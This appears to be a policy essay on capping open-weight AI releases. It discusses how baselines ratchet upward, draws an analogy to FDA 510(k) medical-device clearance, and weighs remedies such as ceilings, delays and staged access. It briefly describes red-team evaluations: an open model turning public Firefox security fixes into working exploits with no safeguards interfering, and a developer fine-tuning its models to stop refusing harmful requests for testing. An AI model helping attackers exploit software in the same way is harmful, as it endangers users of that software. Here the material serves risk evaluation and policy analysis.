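OpenAI's position is less specific than Anthropic's. Its spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese models were "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework that would let the government evaluate new models quickly, manage risks and give powerful tools to cyber defenders. The company had not explained how it would treat open models. In Massachusetts, it endorsed a safety bill that lacked the independent testing every six months required by Anthropic's preferred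 version.

Astral Codex Ten notes that Anthropic calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Anthropic doesn't mention that mandatory tests would then lead to a ban on the strongest open models unless regulators accepted the risk or developers found safeguards that users couldn't remove. Many useful models would still pass the tests, so Masnick goes too far in saying that Anthropic opposes a ban in name but wants to prohibit what makes open models good.

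Mishcon de Reya favors a capability threshold with exemptions for small developers, but warns that AI laboratories shouldn't set the threshold alone. A large company can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team, so if the threshold is too low, testing will protect the leading companies from competition, as Lambert fears. In July he expected that within six months the government would ban or indefinitely delay open models meaningfully more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He also expected any such limit to rise far more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because developers of closed models lobby more effectively.

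American tests alone would have little effect on the baseline while the strongest open models come from China. The tests could delay an American release, but a Chinese developer could publish an equally strong model without taking them. Lambert argues that only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, and Amodei also thinks effective testing would have to include China. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it would also serve China's interests. AsiaOne reports that the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI in September 2026, but these still fall well short of a common test for open releases.

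## How the baseline ratchets upward, and what can limit it

Nobody can withdraw published weights, so every increase in the baseline is permanent, even one that a regulator later regrets. Something else has to raise the baseline, though, since permanence only keeps it from falling.

Under a release cap with a margin, the permitted releases can themselves raise the baseline. Suppose the best open model scores 100 and the cap lets developers exceed it by 5%. One developer releases an open model at 105, which becomes the new baseline, and the next can then release one at 110.25. Each release is only slightly stronger than the one before, so officials may never have to decide whether they would have allowed the final model at the start. A pegged exemption doesn't raise its own baseline in this way, because the closed models it exempts from a duty stay closed.

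Developers can also raise the baseline by citing each other's unreleased models. Suppose two developers each have an unreleased model at 110 while the best open model is at 100. Each argues that its release would add little because the other is about to publish. If the regulator accepts both arguments, the baseline jumps by 10%, twice the margin. A regulator can prevent this by counting only weights that people could already download when the developer applied.

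A slower form of this circularity is harder to spot because every comparison may be honest. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Chinese open models before publishing it. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar comparison that the American developer made in 2026 before publishing two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions of both models to stop refusing harmful requests. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

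Thinking Machines called such a finding important but not sufficient. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, would make dangerous abilities easier to obtain. Models at least as strong in the dangerous areas were already available, so the release probably did not change the baseline. But the next developer can now cite Inkling, and Inkling's successor can cite that developer's model. All of these reports could be accurate without showing that models at this level are safe.

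Economists use the term "ratchet effect" for a different problem. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed planners who base a firm's future targets partly on its current performance. A factory that beats this year's target earns a reward but gets a harder target next year, so its managers have a reason to hold back. Developers under a release cap don't have this reason to hold back, because a strong release loosens the next limit.

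Competition probably has a different effect too. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects in experiments without labour-market competition, and almost none once they introduced it. Competition between AI developers would more likely make a release cap rise faster, because more firms would be using the margin. Weitzman's problem would appear in AI regulation if officials based next year's required safeguards on the best ones a company had shown this year. The company might then avoid showing how good its safeguards could be.

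### How small steps add up

If n releases in a row each use the whole margin m, the baseline grows from its starting value B₀ to

B₀ × (1 + m)^n

With a margin of 5%, fourteen releases multiply the baseline by 1.98. A smaller margin slows the growth but doesn't stop it:

| Margin | Releases needed to double the baseline | Time at one release per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 70 | 17 years |
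| 2% | about 35 | 9 years |
| 5% | about 14 | 3.5 years |
| 10% | about 7 | 21 months |

A developer that already has a much stronger model might not need years to raise the baseline. It could publish a weakened version at 105, another at 110 a week later, and so on. A regulator can prevent this by updating the baseline only once a quarter, so that everyone who publishes in the same quarter faces the same limit. With a 5% margin, permitted releases could then raise the baseline by at most about 22% a year.

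Percentages are also a poor way to state the margin on most capability indexes. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, so a 5% margin would be 8 points, more than half of the 14-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra. If Epoch AI added 100 to every score, the differences between models would stay the same, but 5% of GLM-5.3's score would become 13 points. A margin in points avoids this problem and makes the growth steady instead of compound, so fourteen releases with a margin of 3 points would add 42 points.

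In theory, a permitted release can't raise the baseline if there is no margin, because it can't score above the best model already available. But the baseline would still rise, partly because of testing errors. Suppose the cap is 94, a model's true score is 97, and the test has a standard error of 3 points. The model has a 16% chance of passing. If its developer submits five equally strong versions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 58%. Later tests will probably show that the published model exceeds the cap, which will raise the baseline. The highest of many scores also tends to be too high, which adds to the rise.

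Developers can also improve a model after its release, as Z.ai did when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai trained the new model to find security flaws but did not intend its large improvement at exploiting them. A regulator who tested GLM-5.2 in June could not have measured that improvement.

The remaining increases come from developers outside the rule, such as Chinese ones under a cap that binds only American companies.

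### Fifty years of comparing medical devices

Nobody yet knows how far a release cap would drift in practice. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared medical devices by comparison with earlier devices since 1976, through a process called 510(k) after a section of the law.

The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review the FDA requested, reports that until 1976 the FDA generally did not review medical devices before companies sold them. A law passed that year sorted devices into three classes by risk. The maker of a new moderate-risk device had to notify the FDA 90 days before selling it and show that it was "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market when the law passed. If the FDA did not find it equivalent, the device went into the high-risk class and needed full approval, unless the FDA reclassified it.

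The law therefore started with a fixed reference date. But the FDA also accepted comparisons with devices it had cleared after 1976, a practice known as piggybacking. By 1989 the agency worried that a court might reject the practice, and in 1990 Congress wrote it into law. A manufacturer no longer had to show equivalence to a device from before 1976.

The Institute of Medicine found that current decisions rested on chains of comparisons going back to 1976, and that the FDA's records were too poor to trace them. Nobody had individually assessed the devices at the start of the chains. A 510(k) review could therefore show only that a new device was equivalent to "some other device whose safety and effectiveness may never have been assessed".

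*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* counts 183 devices descended from Mersilene Mesh, which was on sale before 1976. The study also looked for public evidence on the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. The FDA's website had no safety information for two of them, which predated the 1976 law, and no summary for another six. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests but not their results, and none contained clinical data.

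The pool of comparison devices also worked like a ratchet, because once the FDA cleared a device, other manufacturers could use it for comparison unless the agency banned it or a court found it adulterated or mislabelled. The FDA estimated that companies had never sold, or no longer sold, 29% of cleared devices, but manufacturers could still compare new devices with any of them. Manufacturers also chose their own comparison device and didn't have to choose the best.

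The 510(k) process rarely stopped a device for being too different from earlier ones. In 2005–2007, about 15% of the moderate- and high-risk devices in the process had new technological features, and the FDA found 99.5% of those equivalent to an earlier device. The Institute of Medicine concluded that 510(k) could not become a real test of safety while it relied on equivalence to any earlier device, and recommended replacing it. It also said it saw no public-health crisis and wasn't suggesting that any particular device was unsafe, though the available data were too poor to show that either way.

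### What the recall studies found

Two studies in the medical journal *JAMA* provided better data in January 2023. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined all 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall, the FDA's category for devices that are highly likely to injure or kill people, between 2017 and 2021. The researchers identified the comparison devices for 127 of them, and 56 of these 127 (44.1%) had relied on a device that also had a Class I recall.

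The study also found that manufacturers had used 104 of the recalled devices to support 265 newer ones, and that 50 of the 104 had a descendant with a Class I recall. Devices that relied on a recalled one were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) used a much larger sample, 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, and identified the comparison devices by using software to extract them from public documents. By the end of 2020, manufacturers or the FDA had recalled 11.4% of the new devices, counting both Class I recalls and the less serious Class II recalls. The probability of a recall was 9.31 percentage points higher for devices that cited three or more comparison devices with ongoing recalls than for those that cited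 no such devices. That increase equals 81.2% of the average recall rate, but fewer than 1% of devices fell into this group, and the confidence interval runs from 2.84 to 15.77 points.

These results fit the idea that faults pass down a chain of comparisons, but they don't prove it. The results could also arise because some kinds of device are more dangerous than others and a new device usually cites an older one of the same kind. Devices can also be recalled after full review. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed 28,556 devices and found that those with full approval had 2.7 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices. Full approval is for high-risk devices, so the figure doesn't show that reviewing them made them less safe, but it does show that recall rates are a poor way to compare the two processes.

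The FDA has since drafted nonbinding guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device*, that encourages manufacturers to avoid comparison devices with design-related recalls. The final version was still "under construction" in a later FDA list of planned guidance.

Medical device review is an imperfect analogy for a cap on AI releases. A 510(k) review is supposed to establish that a new device is at least as safe and effective as an older one, so a chain of comparisons can improve devices as well as make them worse. A release cap limits how capable a new model can be, and a margin explicitly allows each release to be more capable than the last. The cap also uses the strongest open model as its baseline, while a device maker can pick a mediocre device for comparison. A hospital can stop using a recalled device even if the law still accepts it for comparison, but people who have downloaded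 a dangerous model can keep using it.

A release cap does share one weakness with 510(k), since neither requires anyone to show that the first product in the chain was safe. An AI regulator could at least avoid the FDA's problem with records by noting, for every permitted release, which model justified it and what the tests found, which would take very little effort.

### When the baseline is already dangerous

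Epoch AI's Firefox experiment of October 2026 tested what GLM-5.3, the best open model on a hacking index, could do. Software makers often publish a security fix some time before users receive it, which gives attackers a chance to work out what the fix repairs. For *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources and gave the model only information that was public when each version came out.

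The model beat all six versions within the 48 hours allowed for each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, but preparation, including a realistic test environment, brought the total for the Firefox project to more than $100,000. No provider's safeguards interfered, including Z.ai's own. The researchers described the task as a security exercise, but they thought their actions otherwise looked like those of a real attacker.

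The model failed against Google Chrome, even though the researchers spent about as much on that attempt. Ament and colleagues don't claim that open models help attackers more than defenders overall. They told Mozilla, which makes Firefox, about an unknown flaw that the model had used, and Mozilla fixed it. Still, the experiment shows that a model at the baseline can be dangerous. Under a pegged exemption based on hacking ability, a closed model with the same abilities would be free of the rule's duties.

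Z.ai had warned about GLM-5.3's hacking ability before it published the weights, Axios reports. Its two-week delay for security checks didn't stop these attacks.

### A ceiling and a delay

An absolute ceiling is the most direct way to limit the ratchet. The regulator sets a level K that the line may not pass, however strong the open models become. With a margin of m, the threshold at time t is

min(B(t) + m, K)

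The line is set at the baseline plus the margin until that sum reaches K. After that, it stays at K even if the baseline keeps rising.

The drawback of a ceiling on open releases is that somebody must decide how much danger is too much, a difficult judgement that a peg lets officials avoid. A ceiling also denies strong models to honest users. *Beyond the Binary* accepts this, arguing that developers should not release a model at all if they can't do so safely, even if that leaves most of the world without access to some models. But a ceiling doesn't have to be permanent. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers deliver fixes to users faster, which would make the same model less dangerous.

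A delay is easier to agree on because it requires no judgement about danger. The regulator waits for a fixed period d before counting a new open model, so the threshold becomes B(t − d) + m and testers have time to correct mistakes. If closed developers hold back their strongest models in the meantime, the delay also lengthens the adaptation buffer that Toner proposed. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before a comparable open model arrived.

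For a pegged exemption, a delay of d keeps each closed model under the rule for d longer. If the only duty is to guard weights against theft, that extra time is a burden with no benefit. A fixed delay may also be too short after a sudden advance. AISI reported that two closed models in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen.

The following example compares the two remedies: a ceiling of 130, and a delay that keeps a new model from affecting the cap until it has been public for six months. The release cap starts from a baseline of 100 with a 5% margin, and every three months a developer publishes a model that uses the whole margin.

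| Month | Baseline with neither | With the delay | With the ceiling | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 121.6 | 110.3 | 121.6 | 110.3 |
| 24 | 147.7 | 121.6 | 130 | 121.6 |
| 36 | 179.6 | 134.0 | 130 | 130 |
| 42 | 198.0 | 140.7 | 130 | 130 |

The delay halves the number of steps, because the limit goes up only once every two releases, but it doesn't stop the growth. Used alone, the ceiling has no effect until month 18, when the next step would have taken the baseline past 130. With both remedies in place, the baseline reaches the ceiling in month 33, so the delay postpones this by 15 months.

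Now suppose that a developer outside the rule publishes a model at 150 in month 12. With neither remedy, covered developers can publish at 157.5 in month 15. With the delay, they have to wait until month 18. With the ceiling, they can't go above 130, but the ceiling then mostly restricts the developers that obey it, because anyone can download a model 20 points stronger.

The results differ for a pegged exemption with the same margin. Suppose a closed model scores 140. With neither remedy, it becomes exempt in month 12, when the outside model appears. With the delay, it becomes exempt in month 18, and with the ceiling, it never does. Never exempting the model is sensible if the duty is to monitor users for attempts to build weapons, since some amateurs will keep using the closed service. It makes little sense if the duty is to protect weights from thieves.

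### Frozen dates and limits on the total rise

A regulator could instead compare every new model with the best open model on one fixed date. This would prevent a chain from forming, because later releases wouldn't count. 510(k) was originally designed this way. According to the Institute of Medicine, the FDA moved away from that design because fewer new devices would have resembled those of 1976 as technology changed. The agency would have had to give more and more of them a full review or reclassify them through a slow process.

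AI would reach that point much sooner. If the date were January 1, 2026, GLM-5.2 and every stronger model released since would probably be above the line already. The rule would have become a fixed threshold, with the usual problem that it covers more models every year.

The larger *JAMA* study of medical devices found slightly fewer recalls when even the newest comparison device was older. The FDA has nevertheless worried about old comparison devices, and *Does the 510(k) Program Need Predicate Modernization?* (Shapiro, 2019) describes its campaign to make manufacturers use more recent ones. Older comparison devices may be linked to fewer recalls because doctors have had longer to discover what is wrong with them. An AI regulator could likewise allow time for problems to emerge by moving the reference date every year or two, and only after a full review of what people have done with the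 open models released since the previous date.

A limit on the total increase is less rigid. The regulator might let the line rise by at most 10% a year, regardless of the size or number of releases. In the example above, the line would be at 110 after one year, 121 after two and 133.1 after three, almost the same as the baseline with a six-month delay. But when an outside developer publishes the model at 150, the delay lets the line catch up after six months, while the annual limit would keep it below 150 for more than three years after that.

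A limit like this may also lead developers to publish before they have finished testing, if a rival's release can use up the year's allowance. The regulator could avoid the rush by setting next year's maximum in advance and letting everyone publish up to it. The 10% figure would still be arbitrary unless somebody had studied how quickly defenders can adapt.

### Separate lines for separate dangers

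A separate line for each danger would prevent cases like GPT-6 Astra's, in which a general index would have lifted a restriction meant for hacking. But more lines mean more tests and more mistakes. Suppose a model must stay below five lines, and the test for each line has a 10% chance of wrongly placing the model above it. If the errors are independent, a model that should pass all five tests has a 41% chance of failing at least one. To reduce these errors, the regulator would have to test more thoroughly or retest every close result.

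Separate lines can also miss dangerous combinations. Suppose one open model is the best at finding software flaws and another is the best at carrying out long plans. A new model that equals both stays within each line, but it may be able to run attacks that neither of the others could complete. The FDA had a similar problem when manufacturers cited one earlier device for its intended use and another for its technology. According to the Institute of Medicine, an internal FDA analysis found more reports of harm, on average, for devices that cited more than five others. An AI regulator would need to test some whole tasks as well as single skills.

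It is also unclear how well developers can hold back one ability while improving the rest. When Z.ai trained a model to find flaws, the model also got better at exploiting them. Thinking Machines is more hopeful about biology, where much dangerous knowledge comes from particular documents about protocols, conditions and results. It cites early research in which removing such documents from the training data weakened harmful abilities and left unrelated ones intact. But it acknowledges that a model with strong general reasoning might work out the removed information.

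### Staged access

The remedies so far treat a model as either open or closed. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in steps, and choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each one. A developer might proceed like this:

1. Selected defenders use the model through an API, so they can find weaknesses and repair them.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the developer's servers to build tools that detect or block attacks.
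3. Vetted safety researchers examine its inner workings.
4. The public uses it under monitoring, which shows what kinds of misuse people attempt.
5. The developer publishes the weights, if the earlier evidence supports it.

Only the last step raises the baseline. Until then, the developer can watch for misuse, keep its safeguards in place and cut off access. The earlier steps also produce evidence about actual harm, which a comparison with other open models can't provide. Fine-tuning on the developer's servers gives users many of the benefits of open weights, though it also lets people who misuse the model do more than an ordinary API would. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in the idea because it runs such a service, Tinker.

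*Beyond the Binary* suggests similar arrangements for models that pass a safety threshold but would still be useful to science. Credentialed researchers could download the weights through a verified-access programme, as they already do with sensitive medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. The sandbox is safer because a single researcher who has downloaded the weights can leak them, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

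Developers would have to pay for vetting, monitoring and secure servers, perhaps for years. This is hard for a small company that publishes weights partly to avoid hosting the models. Staged access also takes time, and if a rival publishes an equally strong model while the first developer is still vetting researchers, the baseline rises anyway and the first developer will be under pressure to skip the remaining steps.

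Thinking Machines hasn't yet set rules for that decision. It lists four open questions: what evidence should justify moving to the next step, how to treat uncertainty, what should make a developer pause, and how to measure whether society is ready. It plans to publish a more detailed framework with stop conditions. If those conditions refer only to what other open models can do, staged access will slow the baseline's rise without limiting how high it goes.
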